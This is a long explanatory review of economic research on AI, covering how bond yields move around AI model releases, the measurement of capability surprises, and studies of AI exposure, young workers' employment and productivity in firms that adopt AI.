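To interpret a change in yields, economists start from a person who decides whether to spend a little more now or save it for a year at a real interest rate $r$. At the best choice, both options are equally attractive:

$$u'(C_0) = \frac{1+r}{1+\rho}\,u'(C_1)$$

Here $C_0$ and $C_1$ are consumption this year and next, $u'$ is the value of a little extra consumption, and $\rho$ measures impatience. A common assumption is that $u'(C) = C^{-\gamma}$, where a larger $\gamma$ means that extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer. If consumption grows at rate $g$, so that $C_1 = (1+g)C_0$, the condition becomes

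$$1 + r = (1+\rho)(1+g)^{\gamma}$$

For small rates, this is approximately

$$r = \rho + \gamma g$$

People who expect to be richer next year have less reason to save, so the interest rate must be higher to persuade them. With impatience $\rho$ of 1 per cent, expected growth of 1.5 per cent and $\gamma = 2$, the interest rate is 4 per cent. If the rate falls by 0.1 points to 3.9 per cent and neither $\rho$ nor $\gamma$ has changed, expected growth must have fallen by 0.05 points to 1.45 per cent.

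Andrews and Farboodi apply a more detailed version of this model to inflation-protected bonds. They use the interest rates that these bonds imply for periods starting ten years ahead, since AI may take time to affect growth. These rates fall by 0.098 percentage points around the average release, so expected annual consumption growth falls by 0.049 points if $\gamma = 2$. Over 30 releases, the decline adds up to 1.47 points, which would be most of the usual annual growth in US consumption per person.

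That total is probably too high because the calculation adds simple changes over overlapping windows. If two releases a week apart each lower the interest rate by 0.05 percentage points, both windows contain most or all of the combined fall of 0.10, and adding them gives up to 0.20. The direction of the change is also puzzling, because the model implies that investors became more pessimistic about growth when AI progressed faster than expected.

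### Other explanations for lower yields

One alternative is that investors came to see extreme outcomes as less likely. If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be there to collect on a bond. If it creates unlimited abundance, nobody will need the money. Let $\delta$ be the annual probability of either outcome. Saving is less worthwhile when $\delta$ is high, so the equation becomes

$$r = \rho + \delta + \gamma g$$

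A fall in $\delta$ of 0.098 points per release would explain the fall in yields without any change in expected growth. Andrews and Farboodi put the total over 30 releases at 2.93 points. Because $\delta$ is an annual probability and cannot fall below zero, investors would have needed to start with a value of at least 2.93 per cent, or about 59 per cent over thirty years. It is hard to believe that bond investors held that view in 2022.

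Some direct evidence also counts against this explanation. Ordinary and inflation-protected bonds become worthless in the same extreme outcomes, so a change in $\delta$ alone would leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. The ratio did change for maturities of nine years or more, though the change was only marginally significant at the shorter of these maturities and clearer at the longer ones. Greater uncertainty about growth could also lower yields by encouraging people to save as a precaution. In the model, this effect grows with the horizon, but Andrews and Farboodi found almost no sign of that pattern.

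A second explanation is that the gains from AI go mainly to wealthy people. In Caleb Maresca's model, AI enriches the owners of risky assets such as shares, while the people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds expect lower incomes and so save more. In Ricardo Caballero's model, an AI boom enriches households that save a large share of their wealth, and their savings push interest rates down. In both models, yields can fall while expected growth for the whole economy rises.

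A third explanation is that faster growth makes US government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, use rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, tax revenue falls by 572 billion dollars, but mandatory spending, such as Social Security and Medicare, falls by only 43 billion, so faster growth would improve the budget considerably. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would raise the value of US government debt by 1.3 trillion dollars, or about 4 per cent, and lower yields by about 0.70 percentage points if investors fully accounted for it.

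On that calculation, the 0.09-point fall they cite in ten-year yields around an earlier set of 17 releases corresponds to a rise in expected growth of about 0.013 points, which is about a quarter the size of the change that Andrews and Farboodi calculate and has the opposite sign. The improvement also depends on Congress. Tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the late-1990s budget surpluses within a couple of years.

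This explanation is plausible because investors no longer treat Treasury bonds as perfectly safe. According to Lustig (2026), the premium investors pay for the bonds' safety has shrunk in recent years. However, if releases made US debt safer, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of this insurance.

None of these explanations accounts for why yields fall after good news about AI but do not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the news classed as bad may not have been bad. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 good-news releases and also rose, by 0.5 points, around the other 13. These averages come almost entirely from 2022 and 2023, because the probability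 was above 95 per cent by late 2023.

The yields are therefore evidence that investors respond to AI progress, but they do not show whether investors expect AI to raise or lower growth.

### The opposite result for open-weight models

All the leading models in the main sample are *closed*, meaning the company keeps the trained parameters, or weights, to itself. Anyone can download and modify an *open-weight* model. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) extended an earlier version of the study to 24 closed and 23 open releases between late 2022 and August 2025. The additions include models from Meta, Alibaba and the French company Mistral.

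Thirty-year Treasury yields fell by 0.13 to 0.18 points around releases of closed models, with p-values of 0.01 or below. They rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open models, with p-values between 0.04 and 0.08. The average effect of all 47 releases was close to zero. Yields on inflation-protected bonds moved in the same directions, but by less.

The difference between open and closed releases is more reliable than the rise in yields around open ones, which in some tests is small enough to be due to chance. Open models also tend to be less capable, and more of them are Chinese. Björkegren split the releases by performance, by distance from the best model and by the change in Metaculus forecasts, and compared Chinese open models with other open models. None of these comparisons explained the pattern. The Metaculus result conflicts with that of Andrews and Farboodi, though the samples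 differ. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, yields still fell around good-news releases, but the fall was less statistically significant.

If the results hold, AI progress in general cannot explain the fall in yields, since open and closed models use similar technology. The explanation based on wealthy savers fits better, because profits from a closed model go largely to its owners, while a free model spreads the gains more widely. Björkegren also suggests that open models lead more companies to invest in their own AI, and that borrowing for this investment could raise interest rates. The explanation based on safer public debt fits less well, because a free model should also increase growth and tax revenue.

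The 47 windows of 31 days add up to about twice the number of trading days in the period, so they overlap and leave few ordinary days to establish the normal trend. An error in that trend could shift the estimates for both groups, but it would affect the estimated difference between them less than either estimate on its own.

### From market reactions to a series of shocks

Economists who study monetary policy measure how much interest-rate futures move in a short window, often half an hour, around a central bank announcement. If investors expected a rise of 0.20 percentage points and the bank announces 0.25, the surprise is 0.05. The economists add up each month's surprises and use the total in local projections, as a shock or as an external instrument, to estimate how output and prices later respond.

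Amodeo and Briganti (2025), in *High-Frequency Cross-Sectional Identification of Military News Shocks*, offer a method that could suit AI. They collected events between 2001 and 2023 that changed expected US military spending. For each event, they compared the share returns of defence contractors that depend heavily on military contracts with the returns of those that depend on them less. A researcher could do the same for each AI release $i$ with companies $f$:

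$$R_{f,i} = c_i + s_i \times \text{exposure}_f + e_{f,i}$$

The slope $s_i$ measures how strongly investors reacted. If shares in companies that stand to gain from AI rise by 2 per cent more than shares in unexposed companies after one release and by 0.5 per cent more after another, the first release counts as a shock four times as large as the second. The sum of these slopes in each quarter could replace the patent measure in a local projection of productivity.

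Several features of AI releases make this harder than it is for monetary policy:

- Markets may take days or weeks to understand a model. Using the noise figures from earlier, random movements in a 31-day window are about three times as large as the average effect on yields, so the measured reaction to any one release is mostly noise.
- Releases come close together. The models from OpenAI, xAI and Google in November 2025 have almost the same window, and no regression can reliably tell which of them moved prices.
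- The sign is unclear. An unexpected rise in interest rates is clearly a tightening of monetary policy, but a fall in yields after an AI release could mean either higher or lower expected growth.
- The 30 releases cover only 13 quarters, too short a record for effects that take years to arrive.

A series based only on releases would also omit a lot of news. In the study by Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, the companies most exposed to AI outperformed the least exposed by 0.60 per cent a week overall and by 0.34 per cent in weeks without major releases.

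The closest attempt in 2026 measures uncertainty about AI instead of progress. *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty* (Reyes, 2026) counts newspaper articles that mention AI and the economy and use words such as "risk" or "unpredictable". The monthly index covers 1979 to April 2025 and rises sharply around the releases of GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1. The paper uses the index in a VAR with an external instrument that separates uncertainty from positive news about AI. After a rise in uncertainty, share prices, hours and wages fall, while employment and output change less. Most of the data predate generative AI, and newspapers may write more about AI and jobs when the labour market is already weak.

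Other studies in 2026 use releases to answer narrower questions. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) separates OpenAI's price cuts from its new models and finds different effects, which is a reason not to combine the two in one series. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) defines a capability shock as a public disclosure that changes what investors believe AI agents can do, and studies how it affects the value of different companies. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) follows job postings for nine months after one release. None of these studies estimates how AI capability news affects national output or productivity.

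### Capability surprises

Researchers could also measure the news in a release without market prices. A *capability surprise* is an AI system's result minus the result that forecasters expected. Unlike a change in bond yields, it has a clear interpretation, because a positive number means that the system did better than expected.

The writer Benjamin Todd described a large forecasting surprise in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026. Todd had predicted that the best AI system would score 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Models reached 94 per cent by September, 62 percentage points above the forecast.

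This number measures how much one forecaster underestimated progress on one set of problems. By contrast, in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7 per cent. A series based on that survey would show almost no surprise for 2025. If Todd's forecast referred to the same problems, models had already passed it by the end of 2025, so part of the 62 points should be counted in 2025.

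According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the test also changed when Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, corrected errors in 42 per cent of the problems, and scores rose as a result. A forecaster who predicted a score on the old version could therefore have judged AI's abilities correctly and still missed the reported score.

A surprise measured over a year or more also has no clear date. Suppose forecasters expect a score of 32 per cent in January, raise their forecast to 85 per cent as new models come out, and then see a model score 94 per cent in September. Of the 62-point surprise, 53 points arrived before September and only 9 in September itself. Forecasts can go out of date quickly. A mid-January prediction of how long a software task AI could complete by the end of the year already looked too low by early March (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling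 through 2026*, 2026). A useful series would need a fresh forecast just before each release.

Fernandez Fuertes (2025) does something similar for monetary policy, using public documents from before each central bank meeting to estimate the expected decision. An AI version could use earlier test results and published forecasts. It would also need a scale without a ceiling, because once a model scores 94 per cent on FrontierMath, later models can improve on that score by at most 6 points, however capable they are. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) would be a good starting point because it combines many tests into a single capability scale and pairs it with a calendar of release dates.

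Even a well-measured surprise would have to be relevant and exogenous to serve as an instrument. Relevance could fail because a model can do far better than expected at mathematics without helping an insurer process claims. An investment boom that pays for more computing power than forecasters assumed would violate exogeneity, because it would raise both output and the surprises.

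## Employment in occupations and places more exposed to AI

A new AI model reaches the whole country on the same day, so economists cannot use national employment figures to separate its effect from that of other events that year. Most research on jobs since 2022 therefore compares workers whose tasks AI can do or assist to those whose tasks it mostly cannot. A prominent US study found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Denmark shows a similar pattern, but the firms that adopted AI chatbots do not account for it. Economists still disagree about how much of the US gap AI caused.

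### Building an exposure score from tasks

*Exposure* is how much of a job consists of tasks that AI could do or assist. It differs from *adoption*, which is actual use. Researchers usually start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks of each occupation. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock had people and the language model GPT-4 rate these tasks. A task is directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. It is indirectly exposed if that would also require extra software built around the model. Ignoring differences in the importance of tasks, their middle score is

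$$\beta = \frac{\text{direct tasks} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{indirect tasks}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

A job with ten tasks, three directly exposed and four indirectly exposed, scores 0.5. Economists then rank occupations by score and often divide them into five groups, or quintiles. Health aides are in the least exposed quintile and software developers are in the most exposed.

Jobs with high exposure scores will not necessarily disappear, because the score counts a task that AI takes over completely the same as one that a person now does twice as fast with AI. The second kind of change can raise employment if customers want more of the cheaper service.

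### Turning one event into a comparison

*Difference-in-differences* is the change over time in a more affected group minus the change in a less affected one. The four employment figures below come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They cover US workers aged 22 to 25, with employment in November 2022 set to 100.

| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
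|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed quintiles | 100 | 89 | −11 |
| Three least exposed quintiles | 100 | 110 | +10 |

The difference-in-differences is −11 − 10, or −21 points. The 19 per cent in the headline comes from the same numbers. If the exposed group had grown as much as the comparison group, it would stand at 110, and 89 is 19 per cent less than 110.

Neither figure measures job losses. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and becomes a health aide instead, the figure in the first row falls and the figure in the second rises, so comparing the two counts her twice.

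The −21 points measure the effect of AI on the gap only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. This is the *parallel-trends assumption*. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so researchers check whether the groups moved together beforehand. They use an event-study regression:

$$y_{g,t} = \alpha_g + \lambda_t + \sum_{j \neq -1} \beta_j \, E_g \, 1\{t = T + j\} + \varepsilon_{g,t}$$

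Here $y_{g,t}$ is the logarithm of employment in occupation $g$ in month $t$, $E_g$ is its exposure, and $T$ is the first month after the event. The term $\alpha_g$ removes permanent differences between occupations, and $\lambda_t$ removes anything that affects them all equally in a given month. Each $\beta_j$ measures how much the gap differs from its level in the month just before $T$. The coefficients for earlier months, called leads, should be close to zero if the trends were parallel. The coefficients from $T$ onwards, called lags, show the response over time.

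$\lambda_t$ absorbs the effect of a rise in interest rates that slows hiring equally everywhere, so the rise does not bias the estimate. But if higher rates reduce hiring more in exposed occupations, the estimated effect of AI includes that extra fall.

Dube, Girardi, Jordà and Taylor adapted local projections to this kind of comparison in *A Local Projections Approach to Difference-in-Differences*. For each horizon $h$ they estimate

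$$y_{i,t+h} - y_{i,t-1} = \beta_h \, \Delta D_{i,t} + \delta_{h,t} + e_{i,t+h}$$

where $D_{i,t}$ switches from 0 to 1 when firm $i$ adopts the technology. The regression keeps only firms that adopt at $t$ and firms that still have not adopted at $t+h$. To see why this matters, suppose AI raises a firm's employment by 2 per cent a year for several years. Firm A adopts in 2023 and firm B in 2024. Both grow by an extra 2 per cent in 2024, so comparing B with A suggests that AI did nothing. Removing A from the comparison group avoids the error.

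ChatGPT became available to everyone at once, so studies of its release have no earlier adopters to remove. The method then amounts to regressing the change in employment since November 2022 on exposure, with a separate regression for each end date. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors use this form for their main chart. Johnston and Makridis (2025) apply difference-in-differences to industries and states rather than occupations.

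### Young workers in US payroll data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample follows the same set of firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They use a second sample, of firms present since January 2018, to check earlier trends.

Total employment in the main sample rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed quintile, so there is no sign of mass displacement. In the longer sample, however, employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile fell by 18 per cent relative to the least exposed. The estimated relative change was −5 per cent for those aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for most older groups.

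Firms are hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI but are not dismissing more of them. Departure rates have fallen in both exposed and unexposed jobs. Base pay has hardly diverged between the two groups, although the data omit bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

The best evidence that AI is involved comes from data on how people use it. The Anthropic Economic Index classifies conversations with the chatbot Claude by task, and by whether the user is delegating the work or getting help with it. Among 22–25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 per cent lower in occupations with one standard deviation more delegation. The effect shrank steadily with age and was less than 1 per cent for people over 50. There was no such decline in occupations where people mostly use Claude for help, and employment in these occupations grew slightly faster for workers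 in their forties.

Comparing the headline figure in earlier versions of the study with the current one can make the gap seem to have grown more than it did, because only the earlier figure adjusts for changes that affect a whole firm. That figure, from data to July 2025, was a 13 per cent decline. The 2026 revision leads with the unadjusted gap, which was 15 per cent in July 2025 and is now 19 per cent.

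The adjusted estimates have become weaker. They compare exposed and unexposed jobs inside the same firm, so a firm that cuts all hiring equally does not affect them. Under the sample rules of the August 2025 version, the estimated decline in the most exposed quintile has shrunk from about 11 per cent to about 5 per cent in the revised data and is no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the next quintile has held up, at about 12 per cent. With looser rules that admit more firms, both declines are significant, at about 7 and 11 per cent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that these estimates were the most sensitive to two changes in data preparation: a better link between ADP's occupation codes and the exposure scores, and the use of workers' own job histories to fill in missing occupation codes. Because the estimates changed this much when the data preparation improved, they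 are a weaker basis for a precise figure than the headline suggests.

### Did AI cause the gap?

Critics have proposed several other causes, and the revised study tests most of them by adding controls to the regression. The table shows the estimated percentage change in employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile relative to the least exposed, with standard errors in brackets.

| Control | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
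|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Iscenko and Curto Millet raise the rate increases as an alternative explanation and find that exposed and unexposed jobs were already diverging before ChatGPT's release. At their suggestion, Brynjolfsson and colleagues added a control for how strongly employment in each occupation responds to monetary policy, measured by an impulse response estimated with a recursive ordering. The control barely changes the result, because the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, have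 little exposure to AI. The gap between exposed and unexposed jobs also kept widening after rates peaked.

This reply is good but incomplete, because the measure comes from monetary policy shocks before 2020, which worked mainly through industries that make goods. The authors acknowledge that the rate rises of 2022 may have affected software and other office work in ways that those earlier shocks did not.

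Technology companies hired heavily in 2020 and 2021 and then cut back, but this does not explain most of the gap. In the sample that starts in 2021, excluding computer occupations leaves the estimate at −19 per cent, and excluding technology firms shrinks it only to −17 per cent. A post-pandemic correction could explain the remaining gap only if it extended beyond the technology sector.

Frank and colleagues argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) that the decline in exposed jobs began before ChatGPT's release, and the payroll data are consistent with this. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, because office work survived the lockdowns better, and then fell by about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the first 13 points of the fall only reversed the pandemic rise. That reversal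 was complete by November 2022, and the other 17 points took relative employment well below its 2018–2019 level.

However, the decline did not accelerate when ChatGPT appeared, which makes ChatGPT a less convincing explanation. The gap fell by roughly 0.45 points a month between mid-2020 and November 2022 and by about 0.40 points a month afterwards. A researcher who assumed that the earlier trend would have continued would conclude that AI had no effect. That assumption is probably too strong, since a recovery from lockdowns should end once the lost jobs have returned. But if the recovery had ended, a new cause would have had to start reducing the gap at about the same time and at almost the same pace.

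Controlling for the share of workers with a degree roughly halves the estimate in one sample and cuts it by more than two thirds in the other. Critics take this to mean that something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that generative AI is best at the kind of knowledge that degrees teach, so the control may remove part of AI's effect. They treat the estimates with and without the control as a range. They also find a gap among occupations in which fewer than 30 per cent of workers have a degree, which problems with university education would not explain.

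It is hard to separate the effect of exposure from that of education in these data. Graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of workers in any occupation in the least exposed quintile, so the regression has few pairs of occupations that differ in exposure but need similar education. With all three controls, a 95 per cent error band in the longer sample runs from about −19 to +3 per cent, a range that includes both the full effect and no effect.

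Remote work may make managers reluctant to hire beginners, whom they cannot train in person. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) studied the junior share of new hires using online professional profiles and job advertisements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that AI exposure is no longer linked to the junior share in those data once remote work is included. When they ran the same regression on payroll data, one standard deviation more AI exposure was associated with a 1.5-point lower junior share by 2025 than in 2019, and remote work had no negative association. One difference is that the payroll study defines juniors by age, while *The Broken Ladder* relies on a data company's coding of seniority. The payroll estimates also include a significant gap of 0.6 points for 2018, before chatbots could have caused it, so part of the 2025 gap may be ordinary variation between years.

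Rodgers and Kassens (2026), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, point out that firms have been hiring and firing less, which hurts anyone looking for a first job. Exposed jobs often need a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later and depend on current hiring. But the same divergence appears in jobs that need no degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where this difference in starting age is much smaller.

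The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's clients, which are larger than typical US firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the survey figure was not statistically different from zero. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young workers gaining in exposed jobs. Part of the discrepancy comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. Without weights, the survey gap is 5 points. Young people may also be finding exposed jobs at small or new firms missing from the payroll sample.

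Among the explanations other than AI, education looks the strongest, and interest rates and the technology slump look the weakest. The link with delegated work and the concentration among the young both fit an AI explanation well, but the evidence is compatible with an AI effect on young workers' employment well below 19 per cent.

### Danish firms that adopted chatbots and firms that did not

If AI is reducing entry-level hiring, the decline should be larger in firms that use it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) tests this with a late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 highly exposed occupations including software development, customer support and teaching. It links their answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and jobs up to December 2024.

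In Denmark, earnings and hours changed by the same amount for chatbot users and non-users after ChatGPT's release, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. This holds even for daily users. Early-career employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not reduce employment of young workers more than others did, either through less hiring or more departures.

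This is the most direct evidence against AI as the cause of the decline, at least up to 2024, but it has limits. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that expect to grow may be more likely to do so, which would hide job losses. The comparison group also used AI, since about 40 per cent of workers had tried chatbots at work even where the employer did nothing to promote them. AI could also affect firms that never adopt it, such as a translation agency whose clients now use a chatbot, or a company that delays hiring graduates because it expects AI to do their work soon.

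ADP's records do not identify firms, so the US researchers could not repeat the Danish test. Instead, they grouped states by how much people there use Claude. Employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19 per cent in the states with the highest use and fell least in the states with the lowest. This pattern is consistent with an effect of AI, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison of firms because states that use more AI also have different industries.

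In Denmark, 85 per cent of chatbot users spend the time they save on other tasks. By December 2024, users were also more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since chatbots arrived. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers, but too few people moved to affect average earnings.

### Task exposure within firms

Exposure scores give an occupation the same value in every firm. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, built scores that differ between firms and years. They used online CVs from 2010 to 2023 to identify employees who were building AI applications, and used language models to work out what each application did. They then measured how closely each application's function resembled the tasks of other jobs in the same firm.

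Their model distinguishes the average exposure of a job's tasks from how unevenly that exposure is spread. For example, two jobs can both have an average exposure of 0.5. In one, AI can do half the work of every task. In the other, it can do half the tasks completely and none of the rest, so the worker can move all her time to the remaining tasks. A system that files expense reports, for instance, frees an analyst to do more analysis. The model predicts that demand for workers falls with average exposure and rises with unevenness.

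Firms may automate jobs that are hard to fill or that they planned to cut anyway. Hampole and colleagues therefore instrumented a firm's AI use with the growth of AI staff at the companies it usually recruits from. If a health insurer often hires from a retailer that employs many AI developers, some of those developers will end up at the insurer. The instrument is valid only if no other changes affect both the firm and the companies it recruits from, which is doubtful if they compete in the same markets.

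A one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's average exposure to AI reduced its share of the firm's employment by about 14 per cent, while a one-standard-deviation increase in the unevenness of that exposure raised it by 8 per cent. Within firms, employment in the highest-paid and most exposed jobs fell by about 3.5 per cent relative to the lowest-paid. But firms that used AI also grew faster, and once that growth is included, those jobs slightly increased their share of total employment. A comparison of occupations across the whole economy could therefore find little change even though AI was replacing workers in particular tasks. Most of the data predate generative AI, so these effects concern earlier machine learning.

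### Shift-share designs for places

Other economists compare local labour markets. The United States has 722 mainland *commuting zones*, groups of counties within which most people both live and work. Few data exist on AI use in each zone, so researchers estimate it from the industries located there:

$$\text{exposure}_c = \sum_i s_{c,i} \times g_i$$

The share $s_{c,i}$ is industry $i$'s share of employment in zone $c$, usually measured in an early year, and the shift $g_i$ is the national change in that industry's use of AI. Suppose AI adoption rises by 2 points in finance and by 0.1 points in every other industry. A zone with 30 per cent of its jobs in finance has an exposure of 0.67, and a zone with 5 per cent has an exposure of about 0.20.

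A *shift-share design* uses this sum as an instrument for local adoption, and it requires either the shares or the shifts to be as good as random. If it relies on the shares, AI adoption must be the only reason employment grows differently today in zones that specialised in finance decades ago. If it relies on the shifts, industries that adopted more AI must not have undergone other changes at the same time, such as moving work abroad. The amount of independent evidence then depends on the number of industries, so 722 zones provide much less than they seem to.

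Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, applied the design to 2000–2010 and 2010–2020. They measured AI adoption by the growth of 19 occupations that use data-analysis software, and combined national growth in 188 industries with each zone's industry shares in 1980. They controlled for industrial robots, imports from China and the make-up of each zone's population.

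A zone with adoption one standard deviation higher had an employment rate (the share of the population in work) about 1 percentage point lower by the end of the decade. The losses were mainly among less educated and production workers, while employment rose among the highest paid. In the published version, Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2025) also report employment gains in science and engineering occupations.

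The estimate with the instrument is nearly seven times as large as the one without it. Bonfiglioli and colleagues attribute the difference to local booms, which raise both AI hiring and total employment and so hide AI's negative effect on employment when no instrument is used. A more serious problem is that the 19 occupations in their adoption measure include web developers and computer support staff, so the measure may mostly reflect the spread of ordinary information technology. The results are similar when they count only data scientists, but that occupation made up 0.01 per cent of US employment in 2020.

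Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, compared US commuting zones using survey data on the share of firms in each industry that had adopted AI by 2021. Her instrument combines industry shares from 1990 with AI adoption in the European Union, so a boom in a particular US industry cannot affect it directly. Between 2010 and 2021, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered a zone's employment rate by 0.98 percentage points and its average wages by 2.3 per cent. These estimates are differences between zones, and in her model the national effect can be positive.

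Both studies check that later AI adoption is not correlated with employment changes from before AI. Huang's estimate for 1980–2010 is close to zero but imprecise. A steady trend large enough to produce her whole result would probably have shown up in those decades, but one that produced about a third of it could have gone unnoticed.

Huang's estimated effect also looks too large to come from AI alone. Her estimates imply that a standard deviation of exposure is about 0.13 percentage points, or 1.3 more adopting firms per thousand, yet this difference goes with about ten fewer people in work per thousand of working age. Adopting firms tend to be large, and the share using at least one technology is higher because Huang averages adoption over five, but it is still hard to see how so few firms could displace so many people. More likely, the industries that adopted more AI in 2021 were also changing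 in other ways. Both studies also largely predate generative AI, and they find the greatest harm among middle-skilled or less educated workers, not in the office jobs most exposed to language models.

### Scores from 2023 and agents in 2026

Most of these comparisons for generative AI depend on exposure scores that describe the models of 2023. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps using software, can change how jobs rank. For example, a job with five directly exposed tasks out of ten scores 0.5. Another ten-task job, with one directly exposed task and seven that count half because they need extra software, scores 0.45. If agents now supply that software, the seven tasks should count in full, which raises the second job's score to 0.8, above the first.

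Exposure scores also rate each task separately. If AI halves the time a bookkeeper spends on each of her ten tasks, she is still needed to move the work from one step to the next. An AI agent that does all ten in sequence may replace her, yet her occupation's score could be the same in both cases.

Errors of this kind usually make the estimated gap too small. Suppose AI reduces employment by 20 per cent in jobs that are truly exposed and has no effect elsewhere. If a fraction $p$ of the "exposed" group is really unexposed, and a fraction $q$ of the comparison group is really exposed, the measured gap is

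$$-20 \times (1 - p - q)$$

If $p$ is 0.2 and $q$ is 0.1, the gap is 14 per cent. As agents reach more of the comparison group, $q$ rises, and the gap could stop widening while the number of affected jobs is still growing. This calculation assumes that the misclassified jobs are otherwise typical. If they are also growing or shrinking for other reasons, the error could go in either direction.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other exposure measures, and employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by 10 to 13 per cent under each. When they replaced the Claude usage data of March 2025 with data released between September 2025 and April 2026, the decline associated with delegated work shrank only from 9.8 to 8.4 per cent. The gap among young workers therefore does not seem to be the result of outdated scores.

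Recent usage data have a different problem, which is that AI use may be partly a result of low employment. Firms that cannot find junior staff, or have decided not to hire them, may use AI to fill the gap. The 2023 scores avoid this problem because they depend on what a task involves, not on who does it. Researchers could keep that advantage by re-rating the same task lists against what agents can do in 2026.

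## Productivity in firms that adopt AI

Exposure scores measure what AI could do in a job, so they cannot show whether firms that use it become more productive. Comparing adopters with other firms is a more direct test, but firms choose whether to adopt AI, and early adopters are often larger, better managed and growing faster. Two recent European studies estimate that adoption raises output per worker by 4 to 5 per cent, while other studies find little or no gain so far. These estimates are all smaller than the gains in most single-task experiments.

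### Firms that were ahead before they adopted

Suppose firms that will later adopt AI produce 110 units of output per worker, other firms produce 100, and AI has no effect on productivity. Two years after adoption, productivity has grown by 4 per cent in both groups, to 114.4 and 104. A researcher who compares the groups then will find that adopters are 10 per cent more productive, and may attribute to AI a gap that existed before adoption.

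Both groups grew by 4 per cent, so the gap between them stayed constant and difference-in-differences removes it. The method gives the wrong estimate if the gap was already widening before adoption. For example, the adopters may have got ahead by growing two percentage points a year faster for five years. If that continues, their lead grows from about 10 per cent at adoption to about 14 per cent two years later, and difference-in-differences would count the extra 4 points as an effect of AI.

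Firms that adopt AI differ from other firms even before they adopt it. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) analyses a European survey in which 45 per cent of firms with more than 250 employees used AI, compared with 24 per cent of those with 10 to 49. Size is also the strongest predictor of adoption among the Italian firms studied in *The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (Ropele and Tagliabracci, 2026), and the paper cites other Italian research that links adoption to the quality of management.

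One remedy is to compare each adopter with a similar firm that did not adopt. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, did this for 13,331 listed companies worldwide between 2010 and 2025. They used a language model to find evidence of AI use in transcripts of companies' calls with investors, and counted a company as an adopter once it reported AI use in two consecutive quarters. They then matched 1,296 adopters to non-adopters in the same broad sector with similar size, margins, debt and past growth. In an earlier draft, which counted a company as an adopter from its first mention of AI use, adopters and non-adopters showed no difference in employment growth before matching, because adopters' existing advantages hid a slowdown. After matching, adopters' employment grew about 1.1 percentage points a year more slowly.

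Matching can balance firms only on characteristics recorded in the data. A company that plans to restructure may announce an AI programme and cut hiring in the same quarter, and the plan will not appear in its past accounts. Rice and Guerrini acknowledge this problem.

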